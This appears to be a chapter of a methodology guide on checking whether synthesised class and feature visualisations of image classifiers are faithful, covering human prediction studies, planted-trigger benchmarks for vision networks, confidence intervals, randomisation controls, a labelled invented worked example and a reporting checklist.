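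A second experiment, with 23 participants, found the same order. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. It also made little difference whether the researchers chose channels with especially clear visualisations or picked them at random.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references when the test items are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues accept that this might help, but reply that the advantage is legitimate because people mainly want explanations of how a network handles natural images. That reply is persuasive for class visualisation, since faithfulness is a claim about photographs.

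A better argument for synthesised images is that they might isolate features that photographs show together. A set of dog photographs, for example, can't show whether a unit responds to the eyes or the face, because the two nearly always appear together. If a synthesised image isolates the eyes, it should help people predict how the unit will respond when someone covers part of a photograph.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether reference images help people predict how covering part of a photograph affects a unit's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each of two copies. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had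 to choose the copy that would activate the unit more strongly. They were crowd workers in five groups of 50, and each group saw a different kind of reference image or none.

| Experiment | No references | Synthesised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, nine strongest and nine weakest references | – | 72% | 91% |
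| Second experiment, only the single strongest reference | – | 64% | 73% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), covered patches | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

The range in the last cell covers all the alternatives to purely synthesised references: photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthesised images, and photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. None was noticeably better or worse than synthesised images. So the supposed advantage of isolating causes didn't appear, and each type of reference had a utility of only about 7 percentage points.

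People reached 60% without references because a network usually responds to the main object. A rule that always chose the copy with the main object uncovered got 63% without using any information about the unit. Carelessness doesn't explain the low scores, since the two researchers who led the study took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers.

The experiment is imprecise because its fixed-size square often covers several features at once. This would hide some of what people could learn from a precise visualisation.

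### Newer networks and harder photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the test of choosing between two photographs to nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time. Synthesised images helped less than photographs for every network, and newer or larger networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet.

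Synthesised images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped people significantly more than those from an ordinary one, which is consistent with such networks producing clearer images. Photographs were still far more helpful.

The most worrying result came when the researchers replaced the most and least activating test photographs with slightly less extreme ones, the stronger of which was at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. For the two networks tested this way, accuracy fell close to chance with synthesised images and also fell sharply with photographs. People had learned something about the unit's most extreme responses but very little about its merely strong ones, as one might fear from an image that shows only the unit's peak response.

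Participants also succeeded on the easy version partly by using a shortcut. They could notice that one of the two new photographs resembled the weakly activating references and choose the other. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helped. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, which show almost nothing about what the unit detects. Accuracy was still 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

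This is enough to reverse the ranking of two networks. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored slightly higher than the transformer, at 83% against 80%, but the transformer scores higher when each result is measured from its own baseline. Anyone who uses the two-choice task should therefore run the same control.

Colin and colleagues propose two tasks with no wrong option to eliminate. In one, people describe the feature in their own words. In the other, they click on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to respond. The researchers look up the clicked pixel in a heatmap of the feature's response and find its rank $p$ among all the pixels, from 0 to 1. If $p_\mu$ is the rank of the heatmap's average value, the score is

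$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] \dfrac12 + \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{2(1 - p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the average response ranks at 0.7, a click on a pixel that ranks at 0.85 scores 0.75. A click on a pixel of average response scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance. But random clicks would average 0.40 in this example, so it's worth simulating them as well.

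One study tested features inside six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs and their heatmaps together, so the study can't show how much the MACO image contributed. The results also suggest caution about asking people how sure they are. Of the six networks, people felt surest about the features of DINOv2, yet their clicks were the least accurate for it and their descriptions agreed least.

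### Making the prediction task work for classes

All of these prediction studies concern units or features inside a network. The task can become trivial for a class output because the photographs with the highest bee logit, for example, are mostly of bees. Anyone who recognises a bee in the visualisation, or guesses "some insect", will usually choose correctly.

A second study by Görgün and colleagues followed the protocol of the 2021 experiment, with 42 participants and four ImageNet classes. Participants were right every time with images from VITAL and DeepInversion, 92.9% of the time with MACO and 90.5% with the Fourier method. The Fourier score is very high for images that CLIP rarely recognised. The gap between the best and worst methods is also only four answers out of 42. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about 12% of the time.

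A harder version would use two photographs of the target class. Suppose the hummingbird visualisation shows a feeder. The tester can pair a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder with one of a hummingbird at a flower, with the birds about equally clear in both, and ask participants which gets the higher hummingbird logit. A faithful visualisation should give them a reason to choose the feeder photograph, which the class name alone does not.

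Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, use pairs of this kind, though for features inside a network and with an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, in place of people. The two photographs in each pair are similar overall but differ strongly in how much they activate the feature. On a collection of bird photographs, with features from DINOv3, the model's accuracy depended on the evidence it saw:

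| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written description of the feature | 62.8% |
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3% |
| Strongly activating photographs and synthesised changes | 68.2% |
| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.0% |
| Both kinds of photograph and synthesised changes | 74.8% |

The synthesised changes show a photograph redrawn with the feature turned down and up. They added about 2 points here, but on ImageNet they lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4% when the model was otherwise given only strongly activating photographs. That fits the human studies, in which real photographs were hard to improve on. For a class visualisation, the corresponding baseline is a few target-class photographs with the highest logits. If people predict just as well from those, they didn't need the synthesised image, though it may still be correct.

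### Planted features

Prediction tests measure whether an image helps people predict the classifier's output. They can't show whether the image is missing something, because nobody has a full list of what a trained classifier relies on. Researchers who plant a feature know in advance one thing the image should show.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) studied a ResNet-50 with 12 planted associations in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. Each association links a *trigger*, a feature people can easily recognise, to an unrelated class. For instance, the network may classify a photograph containing a fork as "cicada".

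| Kind of trigger | Triggers and the labels they cause | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch added to a photograph | Smiley emoji (bullfrog), clownfish (albatross), green star (orangutan), strawberry (goose) | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole photograph | Jaguar (vizsla, a dog), elephant skin (ice cream), jellybeans (ruler), wood grain (capuchin) | 82–100% |
| Object that occurs naturally in the photograph | Fork (cicada), apple (bucket), sandwich (cellphone), donut (spoonbill) | 31–43% |

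Half of the patches and styles work only on photographs of one class. For example, the green star makes the classifier label a wallet as an orangutan, and is meant to have no effect on photographs of other classes.

The researchers tried nine tools for synthesising images that bring out the label:

- Four were versions of feature visualisation. They maximised either the class logit or the inner units that contribute most to it, and they drew the image either with the Fourier method or with a small network like the indirect encoding in the fooling-image experiments.
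- TABOR, a security tool, searches for a compact pattern that switches the label.
- The adversarial patch method optimises a patch that changes the label when pasted into many photographs.
- Two tools called robust feature-level adversaries do the same, but an image generator draws the patch.
- SNAFUE starts from such synthetic patches, looks for natural images that activate the classifier similarly, and pastes those in.

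For each tool, 100 people saw ten images per trigger and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The ten images were those that scored best on the tool's own objective out of 100 attempts. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools together.

The best result was 49%. The most successful tools were the two feature-level adversary methods, SNAFUE, and feature visualisation of the class logit with the small network. TABOR and both Fourier versions did not convincingly succeed, and no tool reliably revealed the style triggers. Seeing every tool's images at once gave the highest average, but the lead over the best single tool was too small to be sure of. CLIP did worse than people at the same questions, so it was a poor replacement for them.

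The most informative comparison for class visualisation is between the two drawing methods, which maximised the same logit in the same classifier. People could often find the trigger in images made with one method, but not in those made with the Fourier method. A Fourier image can therefore miss a feature that strongly affects the class, so a feature's absence from the image is poor evidence that the classifier ignores it. Visualising the inner units that feed the class didn't help either. The researchers suspect that a trigger usually activates a combination of units, and that pictures of single units contain a lot that is unrelated to the trigger.

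### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition based on the benchmark. Entrants had to help crowd workers beat the previous record of 49% on the 12 known triggers. Yun and colleagues won, setting a new record with RFLA-Gen2, a modified feature-level adversary. At least one tool from the benchmark or the competition had worked for every patch and every natural object trigger, but style triggers remained very hard to find.

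Entrants could also try to identify four secret triggers by any method. The table lists each trigger, the label it causes, and the entrants' guesses.

| | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the trigger works | 24.2% | 32.2% | 17.6% | 40.0% |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
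| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

The organisers accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot", so RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs found all four planted features. There were no options to choose from, so a lucky guess was very unlikely. But experts who knew their own tools made these guesses, so we can't infer from the table what an ordinary viewer would see in the images.

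Prototype Generation is the entry closest to plain class visualisation, and three out of four is a good result for a method with such a weak image prior. It found the chair, the least effective trigger, and missed the potted plant, the most effective one, so the strength of a trigger evidently isn't all that matters. (A Christmas tree is at least a plant, and often in a pot.)

Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising the logit tended to produce features the classifier had learned from ordinary photographs of the class, which hid the triggers. An image of a salmon already gives a high salmon logit, so the search can succeed without adding the trigger, a chair. They replaced the objective with one based on cosine similarity and rewarded variety among the images, but the ordinary features still tended to dominate. They think finding triggers reliably would take larger batches and careful tuning,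 which could make the method hard to use on many classes.

### How far planted features resemble learned ones

Casper and colleagues warn that training of this kind usually creates a strong association between trigger and label, so finding triggers may be much easier than finding real faults. That seems right for the patches, which work over 90% of the time. The natural objects are more like the spurious features that ordinary training produces. A classifier that labels an image "cicada" because it contains a fork is making a similar error to one that labels it "pizza" for the same reason, though nobody would expect forks to be associated with cicadas.

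Several tools exploit that unexpectedness. FEUD penalises patterns that resemble the target class, and RFLA-Gen2 also steers its patches away from the class. This works well when the planted feature is a potted plant and the class is "punching bag". It could work badly for real spurious features, such as water around a drake or a feeder beside a hummingbird, if the classifier has learned from photographs to treat them as typical of the class.

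Some entrants also used a clean classifier for comparison, which an auditor will usually lack. TextCAVs ranks words by how much more sensitive the altered classifier is to them than an ordinary ImageNet classifier is, and RFLA-Gen2 compares the two classifiers' predictions. Without the clean classifier, everything the class normally depends on would show up alongside the trigger, making the trigger harder to identify.

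A tool can score low on the benchmark even if it describes ordinary features accurately. For example, SNAFUE wrongly guessed "boxing gloves" for "punching bag". Gloves and punching bags go together, so the tool may well have found a cue that the classifier really learned from photographs. The benchmark still counts the guess as a failure, because only the planted answer is correct. Casper and colleagues themselves doubt that failure on the benchmark is strong evidence against a tool.

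A correct answer can also overstate how recognisable an image is. Someone who picks "fork" from eight options may have seen only a few pale prongs, and might never have named a fork unprompted. A tester adapting the survey could ask for a free description before showing the options. They could also add a "none of these" option and include classes with no planted trigger, to measure how often people report a trigger that isn't there.

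More recent tests use a less artificial known answer, a bias that the classifier learned from its training photographs. Carnemolla and colleagues trained classifiers to tell faces of people in their twenties from faces of people in their fifties. In one training set, men were overrepresented in the younger group and women in the older group. The other set was balanced. DEXTER produced images for each classifier, and a language model wrote a report on the biases they suggested. People rated the reports for the biased classifier at 4.20 and 4.10 out of 5 for the two age groups, and those for the balanced one at 3.89 and 3.88.

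But the researchers had told the raters about the biases, so the ratings have the same weakness as ratings from people who are told the class name. A stricter test would give people the reports for both classifiers and ask which classifier was trained on the unbalanced photographs.

The same paper has a test with a more objective outcome. It used a blond-hair classifier trained on few photographs of blond men, and the bird classifier trained on photographs whose backgrounds usually matched the bird. The researchers took the words that DEXTER found for each class, used CLIP to sort the training photographs into groups by how well they fitted those words, and retrained each classifier to do well on every group.

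| Training | Blond hair, worst group | Blond hair, average | Birds, worst group | Birds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.7% | 94.9% | 62.6% | 97.3% |
| With groups from DEXTER's words | 91.3% | 91.7% | 90.5% | 92.0% |
| With the true groups | 90.0% | 93.3% | 89.9% | 91.5% |

DEXTER's words were about as useful as knowing the true groups. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this kind of usefulness debugging utility, the extent to which an explanation helps to fix errors. The result is good evidence that the words reflected the known biases, but it isn't evidence about the pictures, because the test would have come out the same if nobody had looked at them.

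## Running the full test and reaching a verdict

A classifier scores an image in a fraction of a second, while a study with people takes days and planting a feature requires retraining a network. It makes sense to run the quick checks first, starting with those most likely to fail, because an early failure can make the later results meaningless.

### The order of the checks

1. Run photographs of the target class through the scoring code, to catch faulty preprocessing.
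2. Score the saved images with the source classifier. If it assigns most of them to other classes, find the cause first, since the later checks might only describe an unfinished search.
3. Read the target logit, margin and runner-up class from the same output, and compare them with the values for photographs.
4. Give the images to outside judges.
5. Shuffle, blur and mask the images, and do the same to photographs.
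6. Compare internal activations with those of photographs, layer by layer.
7. Show the images to people.
8. Plant a feature and see whether the images reveal it. This is usually worth the expense only for testing a synthesis method, not for judging one set of images.

An outside judge's rejection of an image is not a reason to stop testing, because a classifier may rely on grass to recognise sheep, and an image that accurately showed this would not pass as a picture of a sheep. The tester can stop once all the remaining explanations lead to the same answer to the tester's question. Someone who only wants to know whether people recognise the images can go straight from the second step to the seventh. A tester who suspects that a classifier relies on bird feeders can skip the study with people, but should finish by testing the classifier on photographs with and without feeders.

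None of this protects against the kind of tampering that Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated. One of their manipulations made all 512 units in a layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy. They therefore advise outside auditors not to rely on feature visualisation for a network that someone else trained. Such auditors should instead rely on photographs that the company did not choose.

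### How many images to make

A success rate from a few images is very uncertain. The usual textbook interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is a poor guide to how uncertain. If all 40 images succeed, it has zero width, as if failure were impossible. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that with 40 trials and a true rate of 50%, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 91.9% of the time. For samples of 40 or fewer they recommend the Wilson interval or the very similar Jeffreys interval. The Wilson interval is

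$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of images and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, also found that it worked well on small simulated test sets, and they point out that the free software library SciPy includes it.

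| Successes | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 44% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 36 of 40 | 90% | 77% to 96% |
| 144 of 160 | 90% | 84% to 94% |

Generating forty images for one class would take under half an hour with either MACO or VITAL. Görgün and colleagues report 23 to 28 seconds per image for MACO and about 40 seconds for VITAL.

But these intervals apply only to repeats of the same search for the same class. Forty starts for "bee" are no evidence about "teapot", because everything that makes bees easy or hard to visualise is the same in all 40 runs. For example, the classifier assigned 89.6% of VITAL's images for the transformer ViT-L-32 to the right class overall, but Görgün and colleagues say that some classes, such as scorpion and water snake, are not clearly represented at all.

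The statistics of clustered data make this exact. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the variance of an average of $n$ results from one cluster as $(\sigma^2/n)[1 + (n-1)\rho]$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single result and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the cluster. If each class is a cluster, $K$ classes with $m$ starts each are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

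independent images. Suppose that $\rho$ is 0.5 and the budget is 120 images. Making one image for each of 120 classes is worth 120 independent images, and making three for each of 40 classes is worth 60. Making 40 for each of three classes is worth only about six. With a single class, no number of starts is ever worth more than two. If every start for a class gives the same result, each class counts as one observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes for groups of related test questions.

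A claim about one class therefore needs many starts for that class, while a claim about a method needs many randomly chosen classes. Two or three starts per class are still useful when testing a method, because a single start can't show how much results vary within a class. With only a dozen or so classes, listing the results for each class is safer than relying on one average. Bowyer and colleagues found that even confidence intervals adjusted for clustering were unreliable on small samples, and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters worked across sample sizes.

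### Fixing the settings and keeping every image

The tester should choose the classes, number of starts, synthesis settings, judges and edits before seeing the results, because these choices can change the scores a lot. When Görgün and colleagues raised the number of VITAL's reference photographs from 5 to 50, the share of images that CLIP recognised rose from 57.6% to 66.6%. But FID got worse, rising from 40.3 to 58.8, and the source classifier's accuracy hardly changed. A tester who chose the number of photographs after seeing these results could make either CLIP's score or FID look better.

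Some tuning is unavoidable, and the tester can do it on classes that aren't in the final test. The tester can also look through images for ideas, but needs different images to test them. For example, if the tester notices flowers in several bee images, the idea can be tested on images synthesised from new random starts or, better still, on photographs.

Every run needs a number, a recorded random seed and a saved final image, including runs that crashed or produced only static.

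### Controls

The tester uses photographs of the target class to see what a normal result looks like, and photographs of the classes most easily confused with it to see whether a result is specific to the target. For a bee, the second set might be 50 photographs of flies. If the fly photographs activate the middle layers much as bee photographs do, similar activations from a synthesised image are only evidence that it resembles an insect.

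Another control is to make images for other classes with the same settings and count how often the judge labels them as bees. When a method uses class names or reference photographs, the tester can pair the target logit with the wrong name or photograph, for example the bee logit with the word "teapot". If the result is a clean teapot, the name contributes more to the picture than the classifier does.

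The most revealing control is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such controls after finding that many methods produce plausible explanations even for random networks. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which did not correct for its many comparisons, found apparent brain responses.) The tester repeats the whole procedure on $B$ random networks and counts the number $b$ that do at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is then

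$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}$$

With 20 networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. This is enough for one planned comparison, but not for separate claims about 1,000 classes, since about 50 of those would pass at the 0.05 level by chance. At MACO's speed, synthesising 40 images from each of the 20 networks would take five to six hours.

An untrained network has learned nothing about bees, so if images synthesised from it are still recognisable as bees, that information came from the image prior, the reference photographs or the prompt. VITAL might well fail this test, because it matches the activations of reference photographs, and even random layers preserve much of the information in those photographs.

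The control can also mislead. In a related test, *Feature Accentuation* randomised a classifier's layers one after another, starting from the output. The images drifted towards seemingly random targets, as they should, but once enough layers were random, the penalty dominated and the search stopped changing the photograph. An unchanged photograph passes the control trivially, so the tester should check that the target logit rose in the untrained network. Randomising every layer is also better, because *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that randomising only the top ones leaves some activation statistics nearly intact.

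*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes a second control, a network trained on photographs with shuffled labels. This control is stricter because the network has learned from real photographs but has no reliable link between bees and the label "bee". It requires a full training run. The textbook treats these controls as necessary conditions, so passing them doesn't establish that an image is faithful.

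### A worked case

The numbers in this case are invented. A tester makes 40 images for "bee" from an ImageNet classifier. The search maximises the bee logit, uses a Fourier method with small random shifts but no crops, and starts from noise, so it uses no outside information about bees. CLIP is the outside judge and labels each image with one of the 1,000 class names.

| | Synthesised bees | Bee photographs | Fly photographs | Images for 40 other classes |
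|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source classifier says "bee" | 36 of 40 | 42 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 40 |
| Outside judge says "bee" | 12 of 40 | 34 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 40 |
| Bee score kept after shuffling 36 squares | 80% | 45% | – | – |
| Similarity to bee photographs, middle layers | 0.45 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Similarity to bee photographs, late layers | 0.75 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |

The similarities are rescaled scores from the layer-by-layer check. For simplicity, the images for other classes get 0, like photographs of unrelated classes.

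The source classifier's rate is 90%, with a Wilson interval of 77% to 96%, which only confirms that the search works. The judge's rate is 30% (18% to 45%), well below its 68% for photographs (54% to 79%) but clearly above its 0% for images of other classes (0% to 9%). The tester also ran the search on 20 untrained networks, and the judge recognised at most one image in 40 from each. Some of the bee images therefore contain recognisable evidence of bees that came from the classifier's training.

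Among the 36 synthesised images that the source classified as bees, the runner-up was "fly" for 21, another insect for 9 and something unrelated for 6. Among the 42 correctly classified photographs, it was "fly" for 17, another insect for 6, "daisy" for 12 and something else for 7. We would expect insects as runners-up. "Daisy" was never the runner-up for the synthesised images, which suggests that they contain no flowers, but this doesn't show whether the classifier uses flowers to recognise bees. To find out, the tester would have to mask the flowers in photographs.

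Shuffling gives the clearest result. When scrambled, the synthesised images keep 80% of their bee score, while photographs keep only 45%. Most of the evidence in the synthesised images must therefore be small in scale, such as striped fuzz or pieces of wing, whereas the classifier also seems to use larger structures in photographs. The activations are consistent with this, since in the middle layers the synthesised images are hardly more bee-like than photographs of flies.

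The 80% is an average over two different groups of images. The 12 that the judge recognised keep 55% of their score, not far from the figure for photographs, while the other 28 keep 91%. Perhaps the search sometimes produces a whole bee but more often produces only a patch of fur. The tester thought of this split only after seeing the results, so it needs checking on 40 new starts.

The verdict would be that the classifier responds to the images, but an outside judge recognises only a minority of them, and most show bee texture or small parts rather than a whole bee. The images are probably faithful to part of what the classifier uses, but they leave out larger structure that matters in photographs. They may also contain a fine adversarial pattern. The next step is to blur them slightly. If this lowers their scores much more than it lowers those of photographs, the step after that is to add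 their fine detail to a photograph of a teapot.

Changing a single number can overturn this verdict:

| Changed result | New verdict |
|---|---|
| Photographs keep 80% of their score after shuffling, not 45% | The classifier itself relies mostly on small parts, so images without a whole bee may be quite faithful |
| The judge recognises 2 bee images, not 12 | The rate is 5% (1% to 17%), which overlaps with the control, so the test no longer establishes recognisable bee evidence |
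| The judge says "bee" for 10 of the 40 images for other classes, not 0 | The judge says "bee" too readily, so its 12 recognitions are weak evidence |
| The source classifier says "bee" for 12 images, not 36 | The search or the scoring has probably failed, so the other results have to wait |
| Middle-layer similarity is 0.05, not 0.45 | An adversarial pattern is about as plausible as texture |

A real case begins in much the same way. ResNet-50 accepted all of the DeepInversion images made from it, but CLIP accepted fewer than a third. In the one tiger example that Görgün and colleagues give, "tiger cat" comes second for both the DeepInversion image and real photographs. But the probabilities imply that "tiger" leads by a margin of about 6.6 for the DeepInversion image and 1.8 for the photographs, so the classifier favours "tiger" over "tiger cat" much more strongly for the synthesised image.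 These results aren't enough to tell texture from an adversarial pattern, which would require the later steps.

### A decision table

The rows below are common patterns of results, and the columns are the explanations they support. Unless otherwise noted, the image prior is weak and contains no knowledge of the class.

| Pattern of results | Object | Texture | Spurious feature | Adversarial pattern | Failed optimisation | Image prior | Status and next test |
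|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, judges and people all accept; shuffling or masking the object lowers the score as much as for photographs | Likely | Possible | – | – | – | – | Fairly clear |
| The same, but the method uses a generative model or photographs of the class | Possible | Possible | Possible | – | – | Likely | Ambiguous: remove the visible feature from photographs and measure the logit |
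| Source accepts; score survives shuffling but falls with slight blur; judges accept some images | Possible | Likely | – | Possible | – | – | Ambiguous: shuffle smaller squares, then add the fine detail to an unrelated photograph |
| Source accepts; judges name something else; score survives masking the object | – | – | Likely | Possible | – | – | Ambiguous: compare photographs with and without the suspected feature |
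| Source and other ImageNet classifiers accept; CLIP and people don't; slight blur removes the score | – | Possible | – | Likely | – | – | Ambiguous: add the fine detail to an unrelated photograph |
| Source accepts; copies retrained from other random starts reject | – | – | – | Likely | – | – | Fairly clear: a quirk of one set of weights |
| Source rejects; wrong labels are scattered; a longer search helps | – | – | – | – | Likely | – | Fairly clear: repeat the test with the longer search |
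| Source rejects; the same rival wins from every start | Possible | Possible | Possible | – | Possible | – | Ambiguous: check the rival on photographs, then maximise the log-probability |
| Judges recognise images from an untrained network almost as often | – | – | – | – | – | Likely | Ambiguous: test the judge on images for other classes, since it may simply favour this label |

Many published images come with too few results to choose a row. The noisy "bell pepper" image from Nguyen and colleagues suggests an adversarial pattern, but we would need to test it on other classifiers to tell whether the pattern is a quirk of one network or something many networks learn from the same photographs.

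If two explanations remain, the verdict should include both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that interpretability researchers in general report all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well instead of picking one. For the bee images, "texture, or possibly a fine adversarial pattern" is a good result.

### What a report should contain

There seems to be no published reporting checklist for class visualisation. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose the closest equivalent, a ten-item list for heatmaps that show which parts of an input influenced a prediction. They call it a proposal, not an agreed standard. Several items apply unchanged to class visualisation, including the exact output under study, random seeds, uncertainty, randomisation controls and known failure modes. Their sample entry for a ResNet-50 fits in one short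 paragraph, so a report needn't be long.

Adapted to class visualisation, and with the controls and open alternatives that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks for, the list might be:

1. The claim: whether the images are meant to activate the classifier, be recognisable or be faithful, and for which classes.
2. The classifier's architecture, weights, training data, preprocessing and accuracy on photographs, and who trained it.
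3. The synthesis objective, penalties, transformations, starting image and number of steps, and every source of outside knowledge, such as photographs, class names or a generative model.
4. How the tester chose the classes and settings, and which choices came after seeing results.
5. The number of runs started, the random seeds and all the final images, including failures.
6. Counts as well as percentages, with intervals, and separate results for each class where there are few classes.
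7. Target logits, margins and runner-up classes, next to those for photographs.
8. The outside judges, their exact questions or label lists, what they share with the source classifier, and their false alarms.
9. The size and strength of each edit, the layers compared, and the same measurements on photographs.
10. What any human participants knew before they answered, and what they had to do.
11. Results for every control, including the untrained networks.
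12. The explanations that remain possible, and the test that would separate them.
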